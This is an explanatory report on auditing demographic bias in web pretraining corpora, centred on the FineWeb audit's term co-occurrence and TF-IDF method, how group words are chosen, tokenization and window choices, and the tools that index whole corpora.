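# Measuring demographic bias in web pretraining corpora through term co-occurrence and TF-IDF

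## Web corpora and what it means to call them biased

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text on which a language model first learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Much of that text comes from the public web, and it runs to trillions of tokens, far more than anyone could read. Researchers therefore use word counts to study how it portrays groups such as women, Muslims or old people. They collect the documents that contain a word naming the group, then work out which other words co-occur with it, meaning they appear in the same stretch of text, unusually often. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) published an audit of this kind in *The FineWeb Datasets*. It covers FineWeb, a public corpus of 15 trillion tokens that they built at the AI company Hugging Face. The conclusions such a count can support depend on how the text got into the corpus and on which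 of several meanings of "bias" is used.

### From crawled pages to a corpus

Common Crawl is a public archive of website snapshots that has been running since 2007. It had produced 100 snapshots, or crawls, when Penedo and colleagues wrote, and FineWeb draws on 96 of them. The raw pages are full of menus, adverts, cookie notices and copies of other pages, so most of the work of making a corpus is removing unwanted text.

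Common Crawl provides a text version of each page, but it keeps too much menu text, so the team first extracted the main text from the original HTML with an open-source library. They then dropped addresses on a blocklist of adult sites, kept only pages that a language classifier scored at 0.65 or higher for English, and used rules from an earlier corpus to filter out low-quality and repetitive text. These steps left about 36 trillion tokens.

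Removing duplicates affects word counts. The team used MinHash, a method that reduces each document's overlapping five-word runs to a short signature, here 112 numbers in 14 groups of eight. Two documents count as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any one group. If s is the similarity of their sets of five-word runs, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, which is 77% at s = 0.75 and 98.8% at s = 0.85. The team kept one document, chosen at random, from each cluster of duplicates.

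The FineWeb team first removed duplicates across all the crawls at once. This left only 4 trillion tokens, and models trained on them did hardly better than models trained on text with the duplicates left in. In one crawl from 2013, the tenth that remained was worse than the nine tenths they had removed, with more adverts and more incoherent lists of keywords. So the team removed duplicates within each crawl separately, which left 20 trillion tokens. A page that appears in fifty crawls can therefore be in FineWeb fifty times, which gives it fifty chances of landing in an auditor's random sample.

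Further filters, some from an older corpus and three of the team's own, removed pages with placeholder text, pages where hardly any lines end in punctuation, pages with repeated lines, and pages of mostly very short lines. Fifteen trillion tokens remained. Penedo and colleagues chose among the options at each stage by training small models on the resulting text and comparing their scores on benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. None of those benchmarks measures how social groups are portrayed, so any effect the filters had on that portrayal was a side effect.

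FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb that a classifier selected for educational value. It has 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of FineWeb. The team had a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, grade 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 on their usefulness for teaching schoolchildren. They then trained a classifier that needs much less compute to imitate the grades, ran it over all of FineWeb and kept the pages that scored 3 or more. Models trained on the subset do better on exam-style questions than models trained on FineWeb. On ARC, a set of science questions, accuracy rose from 46% to 57%. The subset also has a larger share of pages on education, history and politics, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel. An auditor can run the same count on both corpora to see how selecting pages changes the words that appear near mentions of a group.

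### What next-token training does with associations

During pretraining, a model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the model to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The text has no labels marking it as true, fair or out of date.

Suppose a corpus contains the phrase "the woman worked as a" 1,000 times, followed by "nurse" 30 times and "surgeon" five times. A model that sees only those five words gets the lowest possible loss by giving "nurse" a probability of 0.03 and "surgeon" 0.005. The training objective therefore rewards a model for reproducing the proportions in the text, whatever produced them.

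Real models predict from far more than five words. The small models that Penedo and colleagues trained took in 2,048 tokens at a time, so a group word near the top of a page could affect predictions many paragraphs down. This is one argument for counting co-occurrence across the whole document, though "woman" in the first line and "police" in the last may have nothing to do with each other. Also, people seldom talk to the base model, which has only been through pretraining. Post-training, the later tuning that turns it into an assistant, changes its behaviour again. Associations in the corpus are a plausible cause of associations in a model's output, but measuring how much carries over requires experiments on models.

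### Why measure the data as well as the model

Mitchell, Luccioni and colleagues (2022) argue in *Measuring Data* that testing only a model's output, even if the harm occurs there, leaves developers training models on data they know very little about and facing behaviour they can neither predict nor trace. Developers can measure the data before training, when they can still leave a source out. The measurements also let people compare one corpus with another, or one batch of collected text with the next.

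Counting words in a sample also takes far less computation than training models to compare datasets. The FineWeb team trained more than 70 models to compare ways of processing the data, using an estimated 80,000 hours of computation on high-end GPUs. Word counts also don't depend on an outside model. Margaret Mitchell, who also co-wrote the FineWeb paper, and her colleagues point out that some popular measurements of text, such as perplexity (how badly a given language model predicts it), do depend on one and inherit its biases. Word counts still reflect somebody's decision about which words to count, and Mitchell and her colleagues warn that numbers reported without their assumptions can lend "an undeserved veneer of objectivity" to a partial evaluation.

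*Measuring Data* classes co-occurrence as a measure of association, and notes that such measures take a lot of computation when applied to every pair of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 words has about five billion pairs, while pairing eleven group words with the whole vocabulary gives 1.1 million. Audits start from a short list of group words largely for this reason.

*SoUnD Framework*, by Díaz, Dev and colleagues, addresses a different difficulty, which is that web text has no labels. Earlier fairness audits mostly dealt with labelled data, where auditors could use the labels to decide what to count and compare. The framework organizes an audit of unlabelled data around three questions: who is in it, what is in it, and how the two are associated. Identity terms, pronouns and dialect help answer the first question; topics, sexual or violent content and the source of a page help answer the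 second. Díaz, Dev and colleagues tried the framework on a web corpus and on a collection of 400 million captioned images. Examining every possible combination would produce too many results to manage, so they advise moving from general questions to specific ones, guided by a decision such as whether to filter the data, rebalance it or use it at all. Under this framework, the FineWeb audit covers who is in the corpus and which words appear with them. Penedo and colleagues also mapped the topics in FineWeb, but they did not break the map down by group.

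The European Union's AI Act now adds a legal reason. Its *Annex XI* requires providers of general-purpose models, except some open-source ones, to document their training data, including "methods to detect identifiable biases, where applicable". The amendments of July 2026 did not suspend or defer the duties on such models, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, part of a voluntary code of practice, recommends 200 words for the entry on bias detection, and authorities see it only on request.

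### Four things that people call bias

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni et al., 2025) lists sixteen types of data bias from the literature, many of which overlap. It uses a general definition from a technical report by the standards body ISO, in which data bias means properties of the data that, if unaddressed, lead to AI systems that work better or worse for different groups. Because this definition includes an effect on the system, a strict reading would mean that nobody could establish bias from text alone. In practice, researchers use the word for features of the text itself, and four of these matter for an audit like FineWeb's.

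The simplest form of bias is unequal frequency. In FineWeb, "man" is much more common than "woman" or "non-binary", and "christian" is much more common than the other religion words in the audit. Görge and colleagues measure this imbalance by comparing each group's share of the mentions with an equal share and taking half the sum of the absolute differences. If three quarters of the gendered words in a corpus are male and one quarter female, the score is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. They acknowledge that English has more Christian than Buddhist vocabulary for historical reasons, so we should expect some imbalance in any English corpus. The same counts would give different scores if they were compared with the population of the world or of the English-speaking countries.

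Skewed association is a difference in the words that surround the groups' names. The words "dating" and "singles" have far more weight in FineWeb documents that contain "jewish" than in those that contain "atheist". A dating site's list of links could produce this difference, even if no one wrote a sentence about Jewish people's love lives. Many skews are also unsurprising, such as the association between "young" and "school".

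A stereotype is a claim or belief about what the members of a group are like, such as "women are bad drivers". Görge and colleagues use a definition based on "beliefs and expectations about probable traits and behavior". They separate explicit stereotypes, which a reader can point to in a passage, from implicit ones, which appear only as a pattern across a dataset. Mitchell and colleagues use the term more broadly, and call a strong association between "woman" and "smile" a toxic stereotype. Under the narrower definition, somebody would first have to show that the pairing reflects a belief about women.

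A corpus can also contain hostile description, which is text that insults, demeans or threatens a group, such as a forum post that calls immigrants vermin. It differs from stereotyping because a stereotype can be flattering, and an insult may express only contempt. Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that a significant number of toxic or harmful documents remain in FineWeb. They filtered such material by web address, which can miss abusive comments on respectable sites.

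Of the four, skewed association is the one that co-occurrence measures directly. Co-occurrence does not measure unequal frequency, because an association score averaged over documents can be the same for a group with a thousand documents as for a group with a million. To measure frequency, an auditor has to count the group words themselves, which is easy to do while collecting the documents.

A stereotype shows up in the counts only when people repeat it so often, and in such similar words, that the vocabulary around the group shifts. Even then, an article that refutes the claim about women drivers contributes the same words as one that makes it. Hostile description is even harder to detect. Hostile words may appear in a group's list, but the counts do not show whether people are abusing the group or accusing it of abuse. For example, "police" is among the words that stand out for "man" in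 FineWeb, but the score does not show whether the man was the officer, the suspect or the person who called for help. A post that uses a slur instead of the group's ordinary name may not be counted at all, because the auditor searched for the ordinary name.

### The FineWeb audit in outline

Penedo and colleagues worked on random samples of about 10 billion tokens each from FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb sample is less than a thousandth of that corpus. They chose eleven subgroup terms, each a word for a demographic group defined by age, gender or religion. They then analyzed associations in five steps.

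1. Build a vocabulary of all the words that occur at least twice in the dataset.
2. Extract every document that contains a given subgroup term.
3. Compute TF-IDF, a weight that favours words frequent in one document and rare in others, for the vocabulary words in those documents.
4. Subtract an average from each word's score, to see how far the word stands out for that term.
5. Keep the words whose score is above zero.

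The procedure takes little compute, and anyone with the corpus can repeat it. It counts only the exact term, so a page about a woman that refers to her only as "she", "the senator" or "my mother" contributes nothing to the scores for "woman".

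## Choosing the words that stand for demographic groups

Everything the FineWeb audit reports about a group comes from pages that contain one particular word. Penedo and colleagues chose eleven such words, in three categories:

- religion: "atheist", "buddhist", "christian", "hindu", "jewish", "muslim"
- gender: "man", "woman", "non-binary"
- age: "old", "young"

The terms, all converted to lowercase, were meant to cover groups that English-speaking countries recognize as "sensitive" or "protected". Most of those countries also protect race, ethnicity, disability and sexual orientation, but the list has no terms for these. Words for such groups can still appear in the results, as "Asian" and "gay" do near religious terms. The audit can't show which words surround "gay", though, because nobody collected the pages that contain it.

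### How other auditors chose

In *The Pile*, Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) audited a corpus they had assembled from 22 sources, including books, court opinions and web pages. In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) analyzed ten corpora, including the Pile. Hugging Face's *Introducing the Data Measurements Tool* (2021) describes an interactive program that shows, among other things, how strongly the words in a dataset are associated with identity terms. The four lists have little in common.

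| Auditors | Gender | Religion | Race | Other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penedo and colleagues | "man", "woman", "non-binary" | "muslim", "christian", "jewish", "hindu", "buddhist", "atheist" | none | "old", "young" |
| Gao and colleagues | "he", "she" | the same six, but "jew" for "jewish" | phrases such as "black man" and "white woman" | none |
| Elazar and colleagues | male and female pronouns | names of several major religions | racial words joined to "man", "woman", "people" and the like | none |
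| Hugging Face | common identity terms | none | none | terms for sexual orientation |

Many of these choices have practical reasons. Gao and colleagues left out "they" because they would have had to separate its singular and plural uses. They searched for phrases like "black man" because "black" and "white" on their own often have nothing to do with race. Hugging Face picked words that came up often in the datasets it was working with, which guarantees enough text to measure but rules out small groups.

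Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022) took the opposite approach in *I'm sorry to hear that*, which introduced HolisticBias, a list of 594 descriptors on 13 axes, including ability, nationality and socioeconomic class as well as race and religion. The team at Meta brainstormed terms for each axis, looked up words with similar or opposite meanings, and asked more than two dozen people, including members of the groups concerned, to comment and add terms. The list includes "hard of hearing", "left-handed" and "with a PhD", plus a few invented words as a baseline. The longest of the other lists in their comparison had 479 terms on five axes. Smith and colleagues designed the descriptors to test models by inserting each one into template sentences, but other researchers have since counted them in corpora.

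HolisticBias is a list of American English terms, and most of them describe only one demographic axis each. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) mentions "Black woman" as one of the terms that combine two. The axes also don't suit every country. The *BhashaKritika* project (2025), which generates training text in Indian languages, compiled Hindi word lists for gender, race, religion, caste, and region or language. An auditor who searches only for the word "hindu" cannot distinguish one caste from another.

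### What a single word misses and what it wrongly catches

A search for one word can miss text about a demographic group and match text unrelated to it. Both errors distort the count. They usually distort the associations too, because the pages the search finds are not a random sample of pages about the group.

A search for "woman" misses every page that contains only the plural "women", so the count is too low. Writers also tend to use the singular for one person in a story and the plural for generalizations. A page full of sentences like "Women are bad drivers" would add nothing to the scores for "woman". An audit that searches only for singulars is therefore likely to understate stereotypes. Penedo and colleagues treated "women" as an ordinary vocabulary word, so it also appears in their results as a word associated with "woman", which is not a useful finding about gender.

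Pronouns appear on many pages where the nouns don't. Most pages about a particular woman call her "she" or use her name. Writers use "woman" when her gender matters to the story or when they don't know who she is. Crime reports often mention unnamed men and women, which may be why "police" stands out for both "man" and "woman" in FineWeb. Leaving out pronouns lowers the count and probably skews the associations towards crime news. But including "he" inflates the male count, because it can refer to God or, in older writing, to anyone. An auditor who includes "he" and "she" but leaves out "they" also misses many non-binary people.

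An auditor who leaves out names and synonyms will also undercount groups, some more than others. A page about pensioners or "the elderly" may never use the word "old". People who write about non-binary people may use "nonbinary" or "genderqueer", whereas "man" has no alternative spelling, so part of the gap between the counts for "man" and "non-binary" comes from spelling. The religion terms also differ in grammar. "Muslim" can be a noun or an adjective, while "jewish" is only an adjective and misses "Jew" and "Jews". Counts of "jewish" will therefore tend to favour pages about Jewish food, holidays and institutions over pages about individual people. But people have long used "Jew" as an insult, and Gao and colleagues suspect that this is why the words around it had the most negative tone of any religion term in the Pile.

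"Old" has the opposite problem. It also describes houses, software and jokes, and it appears in ages such as "six-year-old", so its count is far too high as a measure of old people and its associations come out too weak. Suppose "pension" has an average score of 0.020 on pages about old people and 0.001 on other pages. If only a tenth of the pages containing "old" are about old people, the average for "old" is 0.1 × 0.020 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0029. The measured difference from other pages is then 0.0019, when the true difference is 0.019. If a share q of the pages is relevant, the difference shrinks to q times its true size. This seems to have happened in the FineWeb results. The words that stand out most for "old", apart from "old" itself, are "just", "new" and "like", while those for "young" include "children", "women" and "school". "Young" more often describes people, so the two columns compare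 different kinds of text as much as different ages.

"Man" can also mean humanity ("early man"), serve as an exclamation, or form part of the name of an island or a superhero. "Woman" has few such uses, so the extra matches inflate the count for "man" and exaggerate the gap between the two words. They may also add associations from scripture and philosophy. In FineWeb, the most distinctive word for "man", after "man" itself, is "God", and some of the pages containing both words may be about God and mankind.

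"Christian" is also a first name, so pages about the actor Christian Bale and the fashion house Christian Dior count towards the religion. This raises the count for "christian" relative to "atheist" or "buddhist", which are hardly ever names, and adds words about film and fashion to the terms that co-occur with it. Keeping the capital letters would help separate the surname Young from the adjective "young", but not the name Christian from the religion, because English capitalizes both.

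Colour words are harder still. Elazar and colleagues found that "Black" is among the 500 most common words in LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions, where it often describes objects. It is much rarer in C4, a corpus of web pages. A researcher who compared the two by counting "black" could mistake a difference in product descriptions for a difference in attention to Black people. Searching for "black man" avoids most of this error, but the count is then too low because it misses every page that uses another phrase. The pages it does find are also not typical. Gao and colleagues measured a negative average tone around the phrases for every racial group, which they suspect comes from crime reports that use descriptions such as "an asian man".

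The last problem is that writers often don't name a group when they expect readers to assume it. Linguists call such a group unmarked. A journalist may write "a female pilot" but simply "a pilot" for a man, and novels often mention a character's race only if the character isn't white. A search for the group's name then finds too few pages, and disproportionately those where the writer had a special reason to use it. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a paper on DeepMind's language model Gopher, reports that the model generated text with a low sentiment score from prompts with the word "White", but slightly positive text from prompts that named no race. If readers assume that an unlabelled person is white, the word "White" gives a misleadingly bleak picture of how the model writes about white people. The researchers concluded that the choice of groups and of words for them has "a large impact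 on conclusions", and warned against swapping one group's name for another's without considering which group is unmarked.

### How much the choice of words changes the result

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers took words from the corpus under study and seven reused earlier lists; some did both, or drew on psychology or crowd workers. Several lists were themselves biased. One for domestic work contained "mom", so it would link housework to women whatever the corpus contained. Another, for ugliness, contained "fat" and "wrinkled".

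To find out how much the choice of word list matters, Antoniak and Mimno trained word embeddings, which assign similar numbers to words used in similar contexts, on newspaper articles, Wikipedia articles and book reviews. They repeated the training on 20 random resamples of each corpus to help separate the effect of a list from chance. They then measured how close each of six published lists for "female" was to a set of unpleasant words. The results were similar for all six lists in reviews of romance novels but varied widely in reviews of history and biography. A scholar asking whether reviewers portray women more negatively in one genre than in the other would have found a clear difference with some lists and none with others.

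The six lists differed too much to be interchangeable. One began with "woman", "women" and "she", another with "baker", "counselor" and "nanny". Lists of names also performed badly. A list of surnames for Black Americans and one for white Americans both included "harris" and "robinson", and the method could barely distinguish the two lists.

Van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022) replicated Antoniak and Mimno's study in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, writing their own code because the original was unpublished. They also found that the "female" lists disagreed widely. Their results only partly supported Antoniak and Mimno's finding that the method separates two groups less clearly when their lists are similar in meaning. By one of the two measures, this pattern appeared in the Wikipedia and newspaper articles but not in the book reviews.

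More recent evidence shows a smaller effect from the choice of words. *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025) tested language models that fill in missing words, first with 94 pairs of gendered words and then with seven common pairs, such as "daughter" and "son". With the shorter list, the scores fell and a couple of results lost statistical significance, but effect sizes hardly changed. The sentences containing the words mattered much more. This result is compatible with *Bad Seeds*, because the seven pairs were selected from the 94, while the lists that Antoniak and Mimno compared came from people with different ideas of what "female" should cover. Shortening a sound list therefore seems to affect results less than choosing the wrong list.

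None of these experiments used averaged TF-IDF scores, so they don't show how much the FineWeb results would change with other words. The effect could well be larger, because when a single word stands for a group, no other words offset its quirks. FineWeb's scores also depend on the other terms in the category, since the procedure subtracts an average over them.

### Short lists and long lists

With only eleven terms, a reader can guess where each one will go wrong, and the results fit on a page. FineWeb's tables use two columns per term, so the six religion words take up twelve columns, and the HolisticBias descriptors would need almost 1,200. Those descriptors would also form 59 million pairs with a vocabulary of 100,000 words, compared with 1.1 million for the eleven terms.

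Computing time is a weaker reason to keep the list short. Elazar and colleagues' demographic analysis of the 154 billion tokens of C4 took 11 hours and 41 minutes on a machine with 224 processors and cost about $110. At that rate, FineWeb, which is almost 100 times as large, would take about seven weeks and $11,000. But their analysis also scored the sentiment of each sentence, and a program can search for 600 words in one pass through the text almost as easily as for eleven. Much of the extra work for a long list falls to people, who have to check the terms and read the results.

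Short lists are also easier to reproduce exactly. *MABPD* (2026), which presents a program for detecting bias in news articles, includes a warning that rebuilding its word list from the separate data files gives 449 terms instead of the 793 that the program uses. Antoniak and Mimno had similar trouble earlier, and for one paper they never found the full list. Smith and colleagues deliberately keep HolisticBias open to additions, so two audits a few years apart may use different versions. A list of that size also needs pruning. The team that translated the dataset for *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023) kept only 118 descriptors, leaving out invented words, rare ones such as "affianced" and terms that overlapped with others.

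An auditor can only find bias against groups on the word list, which is the argument for making the list long. Smith and colleagues point out that any choice of terms implies a classification of people, and that bias tests most often leave out historically marginalized groups. They found, for example, that a chatbot called BlenderBot 2.0 answered a woman who said she was hard of hearing with "I'm sorry to hear that". An auditor using a list confined to age, gender and religion would not have thought to test for this. Görge and colleagues found that word lists for attributes other than gender were scarce, and they now generate candidates with a language model. They judge a word's relevance by how often it occurs in a corpus such as FineWeb, which avoids measurements based on a handful of pages but can remove the words for the smallest groups.

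A compromise is to keep the number of groups small and use several words for each. *ROBBIE* (2023), for instance, treats "she", "her", "hers" and "herself" as one term. However, a pooled score does not show which word produced it. Antoniak and Mimno recommend comparing the results from alternative lists, which would take little effort for FineWeb. An auditor could run the procedure with "woman", then "women", then "she". If "dating" stood out all three times, the finding would not depend on which of these words the auditor chose. Some researchers avoid lists and use a classifier to detect which groups a text mentions, though somebody still has to choose the groups.

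### Counting the terms

The simplest way to use a list of terms is to count how often each one occurs. Penedo and colleagues find that "man" and "christian" predominate in their counts, and interpret this as an overrepresentation of "hegemonic norms", meaning the norms of dominant groups. The counts also show how much text each group's association scores are based on, which is much less for "non-binary" than for "man".

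Auditors can count every occurrence of a term, so that a page with "man" 40 times adds 40, or count the pages that contain it, so that the same page adds one. *ROBBIE* counts pages, and a page counts as female if it contains any of the four "she" pronouns. Counting pages stops one long novel from outweighing hundreds of short articles, but it also gives a novel that mentions a woman once the same weight as a woman's biography.

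The choice of words can even reverse which group appears underrepresented. In *Llama 2* (2023), researchers at Meta counted how many pages in the training data for the model of that name contained various demographic terms. "He" pronouns appeared on more pages than "she" pronouns, which were on about a fifth of all pages. But among the HolisticBias descriptors, "female" appeared on more pages than "male". Writers may refer to men more often but specify a person's sex more often when she is a woman, as in "a female pilot".

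Neither figure is a count of people. A report on a trial may use "man" 20 times for one defendant, while a report on a women's football match may name 22 players without using "woman". If FineWeb retains a page from several crawls, the page's words are counted each time. Many of the men in the text are fictional, and some matches for "christian" come from the names of handbag brands. The counts also don't show who wrote the pages, since a corpus could mention Muslims constantly and contain very little written by Muslims.

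## Building the vocabulary and extracting the documents

Scoring words first requires converting the text into a table of which words occur on which pages. Several choices in that conversion affect the results, and Penedo and colleagues describe only some of them.

### The sample

The audit's samples of about 10 billion tokens contain one token in 1,500 of FineWeb and one in 130 of FineWeb-Edu.

A sample this size is large enough for common words. If the average page has 700 tokens, the FineWeb sample contains about 14 million pages, and a term found on one page in twenty occurs on 700,000. Averages over that many pages hardly change from one random sample to the next. But a term found on one page in 100,000 occurs on only about 140 pages in the sample. If ten of those come from one clinic's website, that site supplies 7% of the pages in the term's average, and another sample might not include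 it. Of the gender terms, "non-binary" is the most vulnerable to this sampling variation.

A sample also misses small clusters of pages. A hate forum with 3,000 pages in FineWeb would have about two in the sample, and a word found on 1,500 pages of the corpus has a 37% chance of not appearing in it. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) argues for searching whole corpora because even a representative sample can miss rare but significant toxic content. This is a good reason not to look for particular content in a sample, but it matters less for an average over a common term, which a few thousand pages would barely change even if the auditor had them all.

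### From text to words

Converting everything to lowercase merges "Women" at the start of a sentence with "women" elsewhere, which an auditor would want, but it also merges "US" with "us" and "AIDS" with "aids".

The program then has to split the text into words. If it splits only at spaces, it will count "woman" and "woman," as different words. Hugging Face's code for another association score splits raw text this way, so users need to remove punctuation first. Apostrophes and hyphens are harder to handle because they occur inside words.

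Penedo and colleagues don't say how they split the text into words, but their tables include "don" and "ve", which are what remains of "don't" and "I've" after a program cuts them at the apostrophe. The "t" doesn't appear, probably because the program discards single letters. "Don" is eighth in the list for "atheist", with a score of 0.021 compared with 0.004 for "hindu", probably because pages that mention atheists contain more argument and conversation, with phrases like "I don't believe". A reader might mistake the fragment for the man's name, which does count towards the same entry because the text is lowercased.

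A program that also split words at hyphens would turn "non-binary" into "non" and "binary". A search for "non-binary" would then find nothing, and the auditor might conclude that the corpus never mentions non-binary people. This didn't happen in the FineWeb audit, where "non-binary" has its own row. By contrast, Elazar and colleagues used a standard method that keeps "y'all's" whole but splits "T-Shirt" into three pieces. That method would also keep "don't" whole, but an auditor using it would have to search for the pieces of "non-binary" as a phrase.

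Many audits also drop stop words, which are very common words such as "the", "of" and "she". The published steps of the FineWeb audit don't mention this, but its tables suggest it. The words that stand out for "man" include "said", "good" and "did" but not "he" or "his", even though those pronouns are almost certainly more frequent on pages containing "man" than on pages containing "non-binary". If a stop list removed the pronouns, the results can't show how often they occur near each group. Most stop lists also include "not", so "he was not violent" adds as much to the score of "violent" as "he was violent" does.

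### A threshold of two

A vocabulary word must occur at least twice, but both occurrences can be on the same page, so a misspelling repeated on a single page qualifies.

At this scale, such a rule excludes little of interest. Elazar and colleagues estimate that OpenWebText, a web corpus of 7.8 billion tokens, has 88.6 million distinct words, far more than any English dictionary contains. Many are not English. A small random selection included strings in twelve other languages, among them Urdu, Korean and Armenian.

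Zipf's law gives a rough estimate of how many words a frequency threshold removes. Under this rule of thumb, the word at rank r in a frequency list occurs about C/r times, where C is a constant. If the corpus has V distinct words and the last of them occurs once, C equals V, so about V/k words occur at least k times. For 88.6 million distinct words, a threshold of two leaves about 44 million, a threshold of ten about 9 million, and a threshold of 1,000 about 89,000. Real corpora follow the law only roughly, but a threshold of two clearly leaves a vocabulary of mostly junk strings.

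A higher threshold would remove most of the misspellings, usernames, product codes and foreign strings, and save a lot of memory, but it would also remove some words that a bias auditor might care about. A slur that occurs 15,000 times in FineWeb would occur about ten times in the sample, so a threshold of 20 would almost certainly exclude it.

The threshold probably makes no difference to the published tables, though. The audit averages each word's score over all the pages that contain the group term. A word found on only ten of several hundred thousand pages scores zero on the rest, so its average is too low to rank near the top. Such a word could appear in the results only if the group term had very few pages.

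### Taking whole documents

Penedo and colleagues extracted the full text of every document that contains a group term, so a page with both "man" and "woman" enters both sets, and all its words count towards both terms.

The tables allow a rough estimate of how much the sets overlap. The word "man" has an average score of 0.046 on pages that contain "man" and 0.019 on pages that contain "woman". Since a word scores zero on pages that don't contain it, the 0.019 comes entirely from pages with both words. If "man" scores as highly on these shared pages as on "man" pages in general, then 0.019/0.046, or about 41%, of the "woman" pages also contain "man". The same calculation gives 15% for the "non-binary" pages.

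Pages that mention both groups make the groups look more alike. Suppose two sets are the same size and share 40% of their pages. The shared pages contribute equally to both averages, so the difference between the averages is 60% of what it would be without them. Leaving them out would sharpen the contrast but discard most text about couples and families, where some of the stereotypes are likely to be. It therefore seems better to run the count both with and without the shared pages.

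The median document in C4 has 227 tokens, but Elazar and colleagues found one in the Pile with 28 million, an encyclopedia of the social and behavioural sciences. It probably contains nearly every group term on any auditor's list, and counting co-occurrence by document would link each of those terms to almost every word in an English dictionary.

### Document, sentence or window

An auditor can avoid some of this by counting words as co-occurring only if they are close together. The usual alternatives to the document are the sentence and a window of a fixed number of words on each side of the group term. Here is an invented passage:

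> The woman runs a bakery in Leeds. She won a prize for her bread. Police arrested a man nearby on Friday.

The table shows which group term each method pairs with the other words, leaving out stop words. The window covers ten words on each side, including stop words.

| Words | Whole document | Same sentence | Ten-word window |
|---|---|---|---|
| "runs", "bakery", "Leeds" | "woman" and "man" | "woman" | "woman" |
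| "won", "prize" | "woman" and "man" | neither | "woman" and "man" |
| "bread" | "woman" and "man" | neither | "man" |
| "police", "arrested", "nearby", "Friday" | "woman" and "man" | "man" | "man" |

Document-level counting pairs the woman with an arrest that has nothing to do with her. Sentence-level counting makes no false pairs here, but it misses her links to the prize and the bread because the sentence about them calls her "she". The window correctly pairs the prize with the woman but also pairs it with the man, and it pairs her bread only with him.

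Counting by document mostly measures what pages are about. When the FineWeb audit links "jewish" to "dating", the two words appear on the same page, but not necessarily in the same sentence. Hugging Face's code counts by sentence instead and records only whether a word is present, so a word that occurs three times in one sentence counts once.

Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, compared two kinds of window. They tried fixed windows of 5 to 15 words and settled on ten words on each side of the gendered word, giving every word a weight of 5%. They note that small windows give more focused information about a word, while large ones capture the topic. The second kind of window has no size limit, and a word at distance d from the gendered word gets a weight of 0.05 × 0.95^(d−1).

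In the bakery passage, "bakery" is three words from "woman" and 13 from "man", which gives it weights of 0.045 and 0.027. "Bread" gets 0.028 for "woman" and 0.043 for "man", so it still wrongly counts more toward "man", but it now also counts toward "woman". A word 100 places away has less than 1% of the weight of an adjacent one.

The weights are necessary because, without them, every word in an infinitely long window would co-occur with every gendered word. "Doctor" and "nurse" would then be paired equally with men and women, and their bias scores would be zero. FineWeb's documents are finite, so its scores don't fall to zero in this way, but longer documents come closer to this case.

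The choice of window can change the scores a lot. Bordia and Bowman's score is the logarithm of how much more likely a word is near female words than near male ones. In the Penn Treebank, a collection that includes news articles and computer manuals, its average size was 0.83 with the fixed window and 3.81 with the weighted one. In articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it was 0.72 and 0.77, respectively. Scores from different windows are therefore not comparable. Papers can also label the same window differently. Bordia and Bowman call ten words on each side k = 10, while *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models* (2023), which uses a version of their score from Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolkit, calls it k = 20.

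### Counting and searching a whole corpus

Auditors can analyze a whole corpus instead of a sample. Elazar and colleagues built one tool for counting and another for searching, and used them on more than 35 terabytes of text with a single large machine. The counting tool divides a corpus among the machine's processors and adds up their counts. Listing the most frequent words in C4 took nine minutes and cost about $1.40. At that rate, FineWeb would take about 15 hours.

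Rare words are harder to handle because a table with an entry for every distinct string may not fit in memory. The tool therefore uses a table of fixed size and computes each word's place in it from the word's letters. Two words sometimes land in the same place, and the tool counts them as one. For The Stack, a corpus of computer code, the estimate of distinct words is 4,294,966,820. This is 476 short of 2³², so the table was almost certainly full and the true number is higher.

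The search tool runs on ElasticSearch, a program that builds an inverted index. Like the index of a book, it lists the documents in which each word occurs, so the tool can find the pages with "atheist" without reading the entire corpus. Altemir Marinas and colleagues used the same program for 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb-2, a multilingual relative of FineWeb, in German, French, Italian and Swiss German. The German part, 634 gigabytes, took nearly eight hours to index. Searching it for an exact word took 0.18 seconds on average. Searches that tolerate misspellings took 3.5 seconds, longer than the two-second limit stated for all searches in the paper's abstract. The main index drops stop words and cuts off word endings, so that "climate" matches "climatic". An auditor who wants "muslim" but not "muslims" has to use the separate exact index.

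*Getting Your Indices in a Row* (Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project from the same group, which indexed 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens behind Apertus, an open Swiss language model. Of the indexed tokens, 4.8 trillion came from a version of FineWeb-Edu with a looser quality cut-off. Indexing that part took six days, at about 10,300 documents a second, and the index was 1.3 times as large as the text. The whole project used less than 0.1% of the computation needed to train Apertus. The index stores word positions, so a user can search for two words in a given order and limit the number of words between them. By searching for both orders, an auditor could count co-occurrence within a window.

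Other systems use a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the program can count them by finding the first and the last. *OLMoTrace* (2025) uses such an index, called infini-gram, to find passages of a model's output in trillions of tokens of its training data. The index takes up a lot of space, but Xu, Liu, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, describe a compressed variant that needs 7% as much. They indexed 46 terabytes of web text, which took 50 days on one machine and would take 19 hours on 75 machines. Both systems find only exact matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) also works on trillions of tokens but allows for inserted, missing or substituted words, so a search for "old woman" might also find "elderly woman".

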